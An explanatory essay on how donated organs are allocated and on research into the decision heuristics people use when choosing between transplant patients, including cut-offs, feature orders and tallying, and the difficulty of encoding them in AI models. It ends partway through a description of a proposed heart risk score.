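# Heuristics in Organ Allocation Judgments and the Problem of Encoding Them in Machines

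## Organ allocation and the meaning of a heuristic

Organ allocation is the process of deciding which patient receives a donated organ. Patients everywhere need more kidneys, livers, hearts and lungs than donors provide, so someone has to choose which patients get them. The choice is partly medical (will this kidney work in this body?) and partly moral (who ought to come first?). People who face the moral part rarely weigh every fact about the patients. They take shortcuts, which psychologists call heuristics. Computer scientists have begun to build models that learn from such choices, and they have to decide whether to copy the shortcuts, remove them, or keep only some.

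### Scarcity and the waiting list

The US government's *Organ donation statistics* page lists 103,223 people waiting for a transplant and reports that 13 people die each day while waiting. More than 100,000 were still waiting after a record year for transplants in 2025, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip*, from UNOS (the United Network for Organ Sharing), which maintains the national matching software under a federal contract. Both waiting-list totals are for a single day. In the official yearly statistics, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Hart, Schladt and Snyder counted 167,230 people who were on a list at any time in 2024. Surgeons performed 46,750 transplants that year, including 28,492 kidney transplants, while 50,481 new candidates joined the kidney list. In the United Kingdom, NHSBT (2026), the public body for blood and transplants,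 counted 8,280 people on the active list at the end of March 2026, up from 6,260 four years earlier. Of the 8,280, 6,813 needed a kidney.

The supply of organs is hard to raise because only about 3 people in 1,000 die in a way that allows donation. Countries also treat trade in organs as a crime, so price cannot legally balance supply and demand. Some donated organs go unused as well. Hart and colleagues found that 29.3% of the kidneys surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2024 were not transplanted, up from 18.2% in 2013.

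UNOS's *Is it really a list?* compares the transplant waiting list to a pool, although people picture it as a queue. A transplant hospital evaluates a patient and adds her to the pool. When an organ becomes available, an organ procurement organisation (a body that recovers organs and offers them to hospitals) enters the donor's details into the software. The software finds patients who match on blood type, immune characteristics, organ size and similar criteria, then ranks them by factors including medical urgency and waiting time. This produces a "match run", a new list for that one organ. A patient can rank near the top of one match run and far down the next, even if her condition is unchanged, because the donor is different.

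### Policy, ranking and acceptance

Three decisions, made by different parties, determine who gets an organ. One is the allocation policy, which in the United States comes from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN). Its volunteer committees include doctors, other transplant professionals, patients, donor families and members of the public. A committee picks an issue, drafts a proposal, takes comments and revises it, and the board of directors then decides whether to approve it. The committee has to make general moral choices, such as how much a year of waiting should count against a better chance of survival, without knowing which patients will gain or lose.

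Ranking applies the policy to one organ. The software computes the order and procurement staff send offers down the list, so nobody is supposed to make new judgments about individuals at this step. In practice, some organs are allocated out of sequence. In August 2024, a federal health agency sent the OPTN a letter criticizing its work. The agency then directed the OPTN to define out-of-sequence allocation, and the OPTN had done so by June 2025.

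The transplant team at the patient's hospital has one hour to accept or decline an organ, based on the organ's condition, the patient's condition and the logistics. *Allocation of organs*, a federal rule published in eCFR, the online text of US regulations, requires policymakers to preserve this freedom to decline. Teams use it differently. In Boston 25 News' *How the US organ transplant system works*, Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, cites a large study that found a roughly 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients get a kidney. Part of the reason, he says, is that some surgeons have more experience with unusual anatomy or with kidneys from older, sicker donors. KJZZ's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait shows the U.S. organ transplant system's complexity* (2026) follows a woman whose hospital predicted a six-month wait for an intestine. She got one three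 years after the crash that injured her, and weeks after moving to a hospital across the country. Both hospitals were under the same national policy, but their surgeons seem to have differed in which organs they would accept.

Most research on moral judgments about organ allocation concerns policy. A survey on who should get a kidney covers the allocation rules but leaves out nearly everything a transplant team has to decide within an hour.

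### Exchange between living donors

Healthy people can donate a kidney while alive, usually to a relative or friend, but the two are sometimes incompatible. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) describes how kidney exchange lets such patient-donor pairs trade. Two pairs can swap if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient, and loops of three or four pairs work the same way. All the operations in a loop have to happen at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney, and this keeps the loops short. A chain begins when an altruist gives a kidney to a stranger, whose donor then gives to another patient, and so on.

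When an organ comes from a deceased donor, the software ranks patients for that one organ. In an exchange, an algorithm instead considers all the pairs together and selects the set of loops and chains with the highest total value, including each pair at most once. If every transplant has a value of 1, the algorithm maximises the number of transplants.

Different swaps can produce the same number of transplants. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others. Each swap would give two transplants but leave one type B patient without one. Unless the algorithm includes a rule for choosing between the type B patients, the outcome depends on the details of the software. Committees have set numerical weights for this purpose, by a process that Freedman and colleagues call ad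 hoc and often opaque. In their own experiment, they drew the weights from survey answers instead.

### Features and the values behind them

A feature is one fact about a patient that enters the comparison, such as years on the waiting list. People argue about features because each one reflects an idea of what is fair or good, and often more than one. For *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues (2020) ran six focus groups with 31 people in Hannover and sorted the discussion under principles of justice: equal treatment, total benefit, priority for the worst-off, personal fault and value to society. The OPTN ethics committee uses a shorter list in *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution*. It defines utility as the greatest net benefit to the community and equity as a fair pattern of distribution, and also includes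 transparency and autonomy.

Life-years gained, the extra years a patient is expected to live because of the transplant, stand for benefit. Someone who would live 8 years with a new kidney and 1 without it gains 7, which is more than the 5 gained by someone who would live 15 years with it and 10 without, although the second patient lives longer. Urgency stands for rescue, or priority for the worst-off. One participant in Hannover wanted the patient with six months left to come before the patient who could wait another year or two. The two values regularly conflict, because the chance of a successful transplant tends to fall as urgency rises. All six groups wanted to honour both, but none agreed on how to trade one against the other.

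Participants interpreted waiting time in different ways, though it looks like the simplest feature. Those with no experience of transplantation treated it as a question of fairness; they thought others should not repeatedly overtake the person who has waited longest. Those with experience treated it as a sign of urgency, since patients get sicker while they wait. A model that contains only "years on the list" cannot distinguish these interpretations, though they would lead to different judgments about a patient who has waited a long time and remains fairly well.

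Age can also matter for two reasons. A young patient usually has more years to gain, so age can serve as a rough proxy for benefit, but some people also hold that the young have a claim because they have had less life. For children, there is also a legal reason to consider age. OPTN's *Ethical Principles of Pediatric Organ Allocation* recounts that Congress charged the network with adopting criteria for children's particular health needs.

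Dependents and past conduct divide people more. Considering a patient's small children means weighing the welfare of people other than the patient. In an open-ended survey of 100 people by Freedman and colleagues, 18 said a kidney policy should consider dependents and 5 said it should not, whereas the Hannover groups rejected family responsibilities on grounds of equality. Past conduct, such as heavy drinking before the diagnosis, raises the question of fault. Such conduct came up 53 times in the same survey as something to consider and 5 times as something to exclude, but in Hannover it caused more moral discomfort than any other topic. Before listing a patient, a US hospital may ask whether she has stayed abstinent, but once she is on the list, her rank may not depend on whether substance use caused the disease. According to the US government's infographic *The Organ Transplantation System*,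 ethnicity, gender, religion and financial status also play no part in matching.

### Heuristics and weighted sums

One way to combine half a dozen features for each of two patients is a weighted sum, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. For example, someone choosing between two flats might rate each from 0 to 10 on rent, space and commute, and give rent three times the weight of space and commute twice the weight of space. The first flat is cheap (9) and roomy (8) but far from work (3). The second is more expensive (6), smaller (5) and closer to work (7).

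- First flat: 3 × 9 + 1 × 8 + 2 × 3 = 41
- Second flat: 3 × 6 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 37

The first flat wins because its low rent and extra space make up for its long commute. Such trade-offs are characteristic of a weighted sum, in which enough strength in one feature can offset a weakness in another.

Now suppose she is sick of trains and just takes the flat with the shorter commute. She chooses the second one without needing to know the rent. She has used a heuristic, a rule for deciding that leaves out part of the available information. This definition follows a review of psychological research by Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011). *Heuristic decision making* describes heuristics as efficient mental processes, conscious or not, that "ignore part of the information". A weighted sum uses every feature on its list, although whoever drew up the list left other things out.

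If the first flat had been cheaper, roomier and also closer, both methods would have led her to choose it, and a friend who saw only her choice could not have told which method she used.

Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier dispute the older view that, as a general rule, a heuristic saves effort but reduces accuracy. They report that ignoring information can give more accurate judgments than weighing and adding all of it, for instance when outcomes are hard to predict and past cases are few. (With few cases, carefully estimated weights tend to reflect chance features of the sample.) How far this applies to organ allocation depends on the question. One can check a shortcut for predicting whether a patient will be alive in five years against what happens. But no later outcome can show whether a mother of two should go ahead of a man who has waited three years longer, so a heuristic for that decision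 has to be defended on grounds other than accuracy.

### Why learn from human judgments

Software already ranks patients and matches pairs, so it reflects somebody's values. The case for learning those values from human judgments is partly practical, because large kidney exchanges are too hard to solve by hand and someone has to set the weights before the algorithm runs. The rest of the case concerns legitimacy. Donors give to strangers and get nothing back, and Oedingen and colleagues argue that public acceptance of the rules is an important condition for people's consent to donate. Doctors cannot settle every question either. Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training is especially helpful for judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) list further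 benefits that proponents claim, including systems that reflect a particular person's values, greater speed and scale, and relief from the limits of human thinking. The last of these is in tension with the method, since a model that learns from people's judgments can also learn their limits.

A model could match people's answers while reaching them by different steps. Process faithfulness is the degree to which a model uses the same steps as the person. Keswani and colleagues, who interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney cases, argue that matching the steps can matter even more than matching the answers. They cite work by Lima and colleagues, who found that people expect an AI system to justify its moral decisions as fully as a human would. A justification that does not describe the actual steps is worth little. Faithfulness also matters because two rules that agree on every case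 in a survey may disagree about the next patient. However, it is not obviously desirable in every case. If someone ignored a feature because she was tired, a faithful copy preserves her mistake, and Keswani and colleagues want models to set aside noise in how people apply their considered rules.

Researchers collect judgments through preference elicitation, which means asking people to make choices in order to infer what they value. They usually use pairwise comparisons, in which respondents read descriptions of two patients and choose which should get the organ. One patient might be a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day before diagnosis and the other a 70-year-old who had one a month, both otherwise healthy. A single answer reveals little, because someone who picks the younger patient may have weighed the drinking and found age more important, or may have ignored the drinking. Researchers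 therefore ask many such questions, vary the features, and fit a model to the answers.

The standard methods assume that a person's preferences are stable, and often that a weighted sum can express them. The preferences of people in these studies did not always fit those assumptions. In Hannover, participants struggled to rank hypothetical patients and gave inconsistent preferences, and some with no experience of transplantation proposed rolling dice or flipping a coin. Many of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed had a method, but it often involved dropping features, setting thresholds or counting points.

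## The rules people use to choose between patients

In earlier interview studies, researchers asked kidney doctors and patients which features should count. To learn how people use those features when they have to choose, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public between January and July 2024. They recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participation, and did not require experience of kidney disease. The participants were 19 to 53 years old, 13 were women, 12 had a degree, and on average they described themselves as fairly liberal.

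### How the interviews worked

Each online interview began with a briefing on dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. The briefing included the fact that patients live 5 to 10 years on dialysis on average. The interviewer then asked participants to imagine joining a hospital committee as a community member and proposing new rules for kidney allocation, free of existing regulations. They said which features should and should not count, then thought aloud while making three pairwise comparisons. Finally, they rated five descriptions of ways to decide and discussed whether AI should help.

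The comparisons described each patient by six features: life-years gained, number of dependents, obesity level, weekly work hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and number of past serious crimes. During the interview, a program built the first comparison from two features the participant had just called relevant. A participant who named dependents and waiting time might compare a patient with 3 dependents and 1 year on the list to a patient with no dependents and 7 years, with everything else equal.

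All the interviewees saw the same second and third comparisons. Keswani and colleagues took these from an experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) because its participants had often changed their answers to them and found them difficult. The values below come from that experiment and fit what the interviewees said about the patients.

| Feature | Comparison 2, patient A | Comparison 2, patient B | Comparison 3, patient A | Comparison 3, patient B |
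|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 25 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Dependents | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Years waiting | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | normal | overweight | underweight | obese |

In Comparison 2, 14 participants chose patient A and 6 chose patient B. In Comparison 3, 12 chose A and 8 chose B. The 82 people in Boerstler and colleagues' second study saw each pair many times. They gave the kidney to patient A in about 63% of their answers to Comparison 2 and about 53% of their answers to Comparison 3.

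### Leaving information out

A later paper by much the same team, *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025), sorts the rules into two stages. In its account, people first discard or simplify some of the features, then combine what remains into a choice.

The simplest edit is to drop a feature. Most participants dropped weekly work hours, either because they thought the feature was medically irrelevant or because they thought it was unfair to allocate kidneys based on productivity. They therefore ignored the fact that Patient B could work 20 more hours a week in both shared comparisons. Three participants found the feature somewhat useful as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Participants were more evenly divided over criminal records, obesity and dependents, so a feature that one person dropped could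 decide the case for another. A weighted sum can easily represent this edit by giving the dropped feature a weight of zero.

Seven participants also ignored a feature they considered relevant if the two patients differed only slightly on it. One of them, P18, noticed in Comparison 2 that patient B had waited two years longer, but called this difference small and based the choice on the five-year difference in life-years gained. A weighted sum would still have counted those two years, at the same rate per year as any others.

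Ignoring small differences can have an odd consequence. Suppose someone compares life-years first, but treats a gap of five years or less as no difference and then goes by waiting time. Three patients need a kidney:

- X gains 10 life-years and has waited 6 years.
- Y gains 14 and has waited 4.
- Z gains 18 and has waited 2.

X beats Y, because the gap of 4 life-years is too small to count and X has waited longer. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X, because a gap of 8 life-years is large enough to count. No score can reproduce these circular preferences, because X would need a higher score than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) showed that people's choices are consistently and predictably circular under specified experimental conditions. Nobody tested the kidney interviewees for this, and three comparisons with different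 patients in each could not have revealed it.

### Cut-offs

Ten of the 20 participants used cut-offs or otherwise gave equal steps in a feature unequal importance. In the clearest example, P3, P9 and P18 asked only whether a patient had any dependents. P18 explained this by imagining one child losing a parent and then two children losing a parent, and could not bring themselves to weigh one against the other: "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Cousins and colleagues class this as a form of "hiatus" heuristic, their term for a rule that uses a threshold to pick out the relevant part of a feature.

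Four participants gave waiting time importance only once it reached 5 to 10 years. The interview partly shaped this cut-off, because the figure came from the briefing on dialysis. People who had heard a different figure might have chosen a different cut-off or none. Two participants proposed an age cut-off that would lower the priority only of patients much older than the rest, as a compromise between expected benefit and their worry about age discrimination.

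A cut-off differs from ignoring a small gap, although both can remove a feature from the comparison. For P18, the difference between 1 and 2 dependents did not matter, but the difference between 0 and 1 did, even though both gaps are the same size. Some computer models of these choices receive only the difference between the two patients on each feature, so they treat both cases the same way.

Tversky's 1972 theory of elimination by aspects is the classic account of choosing by yes-or-no tests. An aspect is a property that an option either has or lacks. The decision maker picks an aspect, removes every option without it, and repeats this with other aspects until one option remains. *Elimination by aspects*, an entry on BehavioralEconomics.com, gives the example of a traveller who first rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, and then uses guest reviews.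 To choose between two patients, the decision maker needs only one aspect that one patient has and the other lacks. An aspect that both have, such as "has dependents" in Comparison 2, eliminates neither, so the decision maker has to try another.

The hotel example follows a fixed order, starting with the most important test. In Tversky's theory, the order is partly random, though more important aspects are more likely to come early. The same person can therefore reach different answers without any change in values. Elimination is also mathematically closer to weighing than it sounds. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that the multinomial logit model, a standard model in which options with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, is a special case of elimination by aspects.

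### Proxies

Some participants replaced a feature with another that is easier to judge. Eight used age as a proxy for life expectancy when discussing which features should count. They didn't need to do this in the comparisons, which listed life-years gained and left out age. Two participants said that a patient's children matter only when the children or the patient are young, using the patient's age as a proxy for the children's. A few people used weekly work hours as a proxy for quality of life.

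In a related process that psychologists call attribute substitution, a person faced with a hard question answers an easier one instead. *A perspective on judgment and choice*, a review by Daniel Kahneman, explains this by accessibility, the ease with which thoughts come to mind, and describes the substitution as typically intuitive. The eight participants, however, used age as a deliberate shortcut, since they could say what they were using it for.

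People often use a patient's features as proxies for something else, which makes it hard to infer their values from the features they use. Some participants looked at past drinking or smoking to predict whether a patient would take care of the new kidney. Others looked at the same habits to decide whether the patient was to blame for losing the old one. Evidence that a patient had stopped drinking should reassure the first group but might not change the second group's judgment. In the interviews, waiting time could mean how urgently the patient needed a transplant, how long they had suffered on dialysis, or whose turn it was.

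### Deciding in order of importance

Participants decided quickly when every feature they cared about favoured the same patient. In Comparison 2, P4 chose patient A based on life-years, dependents and weight, and said of the waiting list, "not even gonna look at that". P4's method became clear only in comparisons where the features conflicted.

In Comparison 3, P4 explained that life-years came first and that the number of dependents would matter only if the patients were close on life-years. Researchers call this kind of feature-order rule lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second only where the first is the same. Four participants based decisions on the most important feature with a significant difference. Their version, called a lexicographic semiorder, combines a feature order with ignoring small gaps. Circles like the one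 with X, Y and Z come from the same combination.

Birnbaum (2010) derives tests that can show whether somebody follows such a rule. If they do, no change in the other features should reverse a decision made on the feature with priority, which is the test called priority dominance. In another test, two changes that are each too weak to reverse a decision alone cannot reverse it together. Somebody who uses a weighted sum can fail both tests, because small advantages can together outweigh a large one.

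By that standard, P3 did not have a strict order. P3 valued waiting time but said that a patient who had just joined the list with one year to live must come before someone in less need who had waited ten years, explaining, "It's triage." Many people who call a feature their "number one priority" may likewise mean that it is important, without giving it priority in Birnbaum's sense. Only a case with an extreme value in another feature would show this.

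### One prominent feature

Eight participants settled a difficult comparison by picking one feature to decide it. In Comparison 3, P5 went back and forth between a patient with a dependent and one with ten more life-years to gain, then, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose B for the life-years. P13 thought the advantages on each side cancelled out and gave the kidney to A, who had waited longest.

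P5 and P13 both decided by waiting time, but they reached it differently. P5 fell back on it as a feature they already ranked high. P13 reached it after judging that the other differences between the patients offset each other, and with a different pair of patients, another feature might have decided the choice. Recording only "decided by waiting time" would omit the step that came before.

Psychologists have long studied how people choose by the most important feature. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choice with matching, a task in which people see two options with one value missing and fill it in to make the options equally good. Suppose someone says that a patient without dependents would have to gain 8 more life-years to have the same claim as a patient with one dependent. If that trade-off were stable, they would choose the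 patient without dependents when that patient would gain 10 more years. If they choose the patient with a dependent anyway, they have given the more important feature, dependents, more weight in choosing than in matching, which is known as the prominence effect.

A later study, *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the same pattern across more kinds of question. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing between options or saying how strongly they preferred one than when matching options or giving them a money value. Ratings fell in between. Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, applied the idea to medical treatments, where they expected people to put health before cost.

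This effect may have influenced the kidney interviews, because Keswani and colleagues asked only for choices, and people rely most on the prominent feature when answering that kind of question. A matching task might have led the same 20 people to make more trade-offs. The researchers suggest using one in future studies because it would show more directly when a person is equally willing to choose either patient.

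### Counting points

Four participants gave the patients points. In Comparison 2, P15 gave patient A three points (for dependents, life-years and normal weight) and patient B two (for work hours and waiting time). P15 then said that dependents and life-years mattered more, which confirmed the choice of A. In Comparison 3 the patients tied, so P15 decided by the most important feature. P12 also tried points, but got stuck when the patients seemed equal.

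Strict tallying only counts how many features favor each patient. It ignores the size of each difference and the importance of the feature, so one extra dependent can cancel twenty extra life-years. P15 began by tallying and moved toward a weighted sum, but never assigned numbers to the weights.

The case for equal weights goes back to Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes looked at 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon and tried to predict how the faculty would later rate them, from their test scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their earlier college. He reports three correlations with the later ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation:

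- The admissions committee's own judgments reached 0.19, though he could use only 23 of the students for this figure.
- A weighted sum with statistically fitted weights reached 0.38 on students outside the half of the sample that supplied the weights.
- A sum with equal weights reached 0.48.

Fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes says they need 15 or 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal weights.

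Dawes also thought that people, especially experts, are good at picking the facts that matter and knowing whether each one should raise or lower a prediction, but bad at combining them. He describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, recorded several features of each, and rated the overall severity of the disease. The ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

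Dawes's equal-weight method still takes into account how large a difference is, since a student with much better grades gets a much higher total. Tallying, which Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues later studied as a heuristic, ignores the size of differences as well as the relative importance of factors. All of Dawes's evidence concerns predictions that one can check, so it does not carry over to the moral question of which patient should come first.

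### When one feature changes another

A weighted sum gives each feature a fixed weight, which does not match how some participants reasoned. P2 and P11 counted dependents only under certain conditions, as the section on proxies described. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A model could handle it by multiplying features together or by using separate weights for young and old patients, but someone would first have to suspect that the interaction exists.

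Asked whether waiting time weighed more in Comparison 3 than in Comparison 2, P17 said yes, because the patients in Comparison 3 were closer in dependents and in life-years. In fact, the gap in life-years was larger in Comparison 3 (10, against 5 in Comparison 2), and patient A had one more dependent in both. P17 may well have given waiting time more weight, but the stated reason does not match the numbers on the screen.

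### Effort and incommensurable values

One explanation for why people use shortcuts even in life-and-death decisions is that shortcuts take less effort. With six features, a weighted sum for two patients takes 12 multiplications, 10 additions and a comparison. Tallying takes six comparisons and a count, and a feature-order rule may take only one comparison. From the 1970s onward, the psychologist John Payne studied how people adapt to such demands. On his account, people have several strategies, which differ in the effort they require and the quality of the decisions they produce, so the task influences which one people use. Some of the interviews fit this well. P14 narrowed Comparison 3 down to a patient with a dependent for whom ten more years would be enough to see a child grow up, chose A, and admitted they would not sleep well afterwards.

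However, effort does not explain why P18 refused to count two children instead of one. Counting them takes no work, and P18's reason was moral. Walasek and Brown (2023) offer an explanation that fits P18 better. They argue that people have no universal scale for measuring everything they value, and can compare options only in light of a particular goal, motivation or state. If they are right, the exchange rates that a weighted sum requires do not exist, so models of choice need ranks and simple heuristics instead.

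At the end of the interviews, participants rated five descriptions of how they might decide: following one's gut, choosing the option one would regret least, choosing the one that gives most satisfaction, applying if-then rules with cut-offs, and giving each feature a priority weight. Most said that priority weights described their process best, with if-then rules second. Yet when the interviewers asked for the weights, people could say only that one feature mattered more than another. On Payne's view, they had trade-offs in mind but had not done the arithmetic, whereas on Walasek and Brown's view, there may have been nothing more precise to report. The interviews don't show which view is right, and the difference matters for anyone who wants to fit weights to these people's answers.

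### What the interviews can support

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 volunteers online, and 10 of them used cut-offs. This is enough to show that some people use the rule, but not how common it is. Even in a random sample, which this was not, that result would be compatible with anywhere between about 27% and 73% of the population using cut-offs.

The counts for single rules are even less certain because they come from open conversation, and a participant may have ignored small differences without saying so. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and then discussed where they differed. The groups also overlap. P4 appears among those who followed a feature order and those who counted points, and P18 among those who ignored small gaps, used cut-offs and relied on one prominent feature. This evidence therefore doesn't support sorting the public into "talliers" and "feature-orderers".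 Keswani and colleagues also chose the shared comparisons for their difficulty, which probably led to more single-feature decisions than ordinary pairs would have.

Self-reports are also limited because people can sincerely misdescribe how they made a choice, as P17 seems to have done. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have left some considerations unexpressed, and that people might reason differently if a real patient were waiting. They also found that many participants in the rating exercise confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

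The answers alone don't show which rule a person used. In Comparison 2, people would choose Patient A whether they put life-years first, put dependents first, or counted points, so the 14 people who chose A could have used any of these rules. The psychologist Paul Hoffman made a similar point in 1960. As Dawes recounts, Hoffman called a weighted sum a "paramorphic" representation of a judge, meaning that it can simulate the judgments although the judge computes no weighted average.

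Studies in Germany and Iran offer some evidence that these rules are not peculiar to 20 Americans. Participants in Oedingen and colleagues' German focus groups wanted waiting time only as an additional criterion, and some considered it fair when urgency and benefit were equal, which amounts to a partial feature order. *Organ Allocation for Liver Transplantation According to the Public Opinion* (Danesh, Nedjat and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with six companions of patients and six nurses in Iran, and two group discussions with five members of the public each. Most participants would consider personal and social criteria, such as being the family's breadwinner, when patients were medically equal. One would accept only waiting time. Neither study set out to identify decision rules, so they show that people elsewhere talk this way, but not how they would choose between two described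 patients.

### One case under four rules

An invented case shows how the choice of patient can depend on the rule. Patient A would gain 10 life-years, has 1 dependent and has waited 7 years. Patient B would gain 20 life-years, has no dependents and has waited 2 years.

For the weighted sum, suppose each life-year is worth 0.12, each dependent 0.5 and each year of waiting 0.1:

- Patient A: 0.12 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 2.4
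- Patient B: 0.12 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 2.6

B gets the kidney, by a narrow margin. The other rules work as follows.

| Rule | How it applies | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2.4 for A, 2.6 for B | B |
| Feature order, life-years first | 20 beats 10, and the other features never come up | B |
| Tallying | A leads on dependents and waiting, B on life-years: 2 to 1 | A |
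| Cut-off at 10 life-years, then counting the rest | Both reach 10, so life-years drop out; A leads 2 to 0 | A |

Someone who believes that life-years matter most could sincerely use any of the first three rules, but which patient gets the kidney depends on the rule. The result of the weighted sum also depends on the exact weights. If a life-year is worth 0.10 instead of 0.12, both patients score 2.2, and below 0.10, A scores higher. Knowing only that a participant thinks life-years matter "more" is therefore not enough to settle this case.

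Changing the patients shows how the rules differ. If B would gain 30 life-years, B's score rises to 3.8 and the weighted sum favours B by a wide margin, but tallying still picks A because a bigger lead on one feature earns no extra points. If B would gain the original 20 life-years but also has one dependent, the weighted sum picks B, 3.1 to 2.4, and so does the feature order. Tallying ends in a tie, with B ahead on life-years and A on waiting time. The cut-off rule still picks A, since waiting time is the only difference left under that rule.

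If A's expected gain in the original case falls from 10 life-years to 9, A misses the cut-off and B reaches it. B then gets the kidney because of a single year if the cut-off is a requirement that patients must meet before anything else counts, but A still wins by 2 points to 1 if reaching the cut-off only earns B a point. Two people who both report using "a cut-off at ten years" could therefore disagree about who should get the kidney.

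## Simplifying rules in official policy and in clinics

Allocation policies leave out information much as the interviewees did, but a committee sets the rule in advance and software applies it to everyone. Some policies use cut-offs, such as those that sort heart patients into six classes of urgency, and others add up weighted points. Doctors simplify again when they decide how to treat a patient on the list and whether to accept an organ.

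Even a policy that ranks patients by a finely graded score applies some cut-offs first. A patient with an incompatible blood group is excluded, however long she has waited. Some of these cut-offs are proxies. Rahmel (2014) reports in *Vascularized Composite Allografts* that France allows an age difference of at most 10 years between donor and recipient for hand and face transplants, though several specialists would rather match size, skin colour and texture directly.

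### Tiers and points

A tier system is a feature-order rule written into policy. Every patient in tier 1 comes before every patient in tier 2, and further features, such as waiting time, only affect the order within a tier. In a points system, by contrast, a long wait can outweigh a difference in urgency.

Two invented policies for allocating hearts show how differently tiers and points can rank patients. The first puts patients with at least a 20% risk of dying within six weeks in tier 1, and those with a risk of at least 10% but less than 20% in tier 2. Within each tier, the patient who has waited longest goes first. The second policy gives one point for each percentage point of risk and half a point for each month of waiting.

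| Patient | Six-week risk | Months waiting | Place under tiers | Points | Place under points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 21% | 1 | 1st | 21.5 | 2nd |
| K | 19% | 10 | 3rd | 24 | 1st |
| L | 11% | 14 | 2nd | 18 | 3rd |

K comes last under tiers and first under points. The tiers separate J from K, though their risks differ by only 2 percentage points, and treat K and L as equally urgent, though their risks differ by 8 percentage points. If J's risk then falls from 21% to 19%, J drops into tier 2 and goes from first place to last. Under the points policy, J loses 2 points and stays second. The main technical complaint against tiers is that, near a boundary, a small change or error in a measurement can decide who gets the organ.

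Tiers have advantages too. A patient can check which tier she is in and why. The committee doesn't have to decide how many months of waiting equal one percentage point of risk, and no amount of waiting can put a fairly well patient ahead of someone close to death. Under the points policy above, a patient with a 5% risk who had waited 40 months would score 25 and come ahead of all three. Someone who thinks of urgency as triage, as P3 did in the interviews, would call that a mistake, though someone who thinks long waiting creates a claim might not.

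The United States already allocates lungs by points. In 2026 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, announced that the network's board had changed the weights by emergency action to make lungs easier to place and reduce how far they travel. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected to shifting points from biological factors, such as blood type and short stature, to travel efficiency. It cited modelling, presented to the lung committee, in which the change raised deaths on the waiting list, especially among patients who are hard to match. A drawback of points systems is that changing one weight alters the trade-offs for everyone on the list, and the people it disadvantages may be hard to identify without a simulation.

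### The six heart statuses

The United States still allocates hearts by tier. Since October 2018 it has sorted adult patients into six statuses, up from three, with status 1 the most urgent. A patient's status depends mainly on treatment, such as which device supports the patient's circulation. Treatment serves as a proxy for danger, on the reasonable assumption that doctors give the strongest support to the sickest patients.

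Heart treatment is only a partial proxy for urgency. Medscape's *Novel Strategy Could Improve Heart Transplant Allocation* covers a study in which William Parker of the University of Chicago and colleagues compared survival across the statuses for 5,094 patients who joined the waiting list between November 2018 and March 2020. Patients in status 5 survived less often than those in status 4, who are supposed to be more urgent, and survival did not differ significantly between statuses 4 and 6. Parker attributes the status 5 result to the fact that most of these patients also have kidney failure and are waiting for a kidney along with the heart. Kidney function predicts death, but a rule based on heart treatment does not account for it.

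Leaders of the heart committee replied that the six tiers work well and separate the most urgent patients better than the earlier system did. This is compatible with Parker's finding, since six tiers can improve on three and still be partly out of order. A separate analysis, *Evaluation of the OPTN Six-Status Heart Allocation System*, used data on patients listed up to the end of 2024 and found that status combined with six other characteristics predicted death within six months better than status alone.

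### A continuous risk score for hearts

The main proposed replacement is the US Candidate Risk Score, or US-CRS, which estimates how likely a patient is to die, or to become too ill for a transplant, within six weeks if no heart arrives. Zhang, Narang and Jasseron (2024), in *Development and validation of a risk score predicting death without transplant*, published a first version. A revised version appeared in the medical journal JAMA on 12 October 2026. According to UA.News' *US develops more accurate index for allocating donor hearts*, its simplified form uses five laboratory values:

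- albumin and bilirubin, which partly reflect how the liver is doing
- estimated filtration rate, a measure of kidney function
- BNP or a related protein, which the heart releases under strain
- sodium

It adds four kinds of mechanical support, from a balloon pump in the aorta to ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs.

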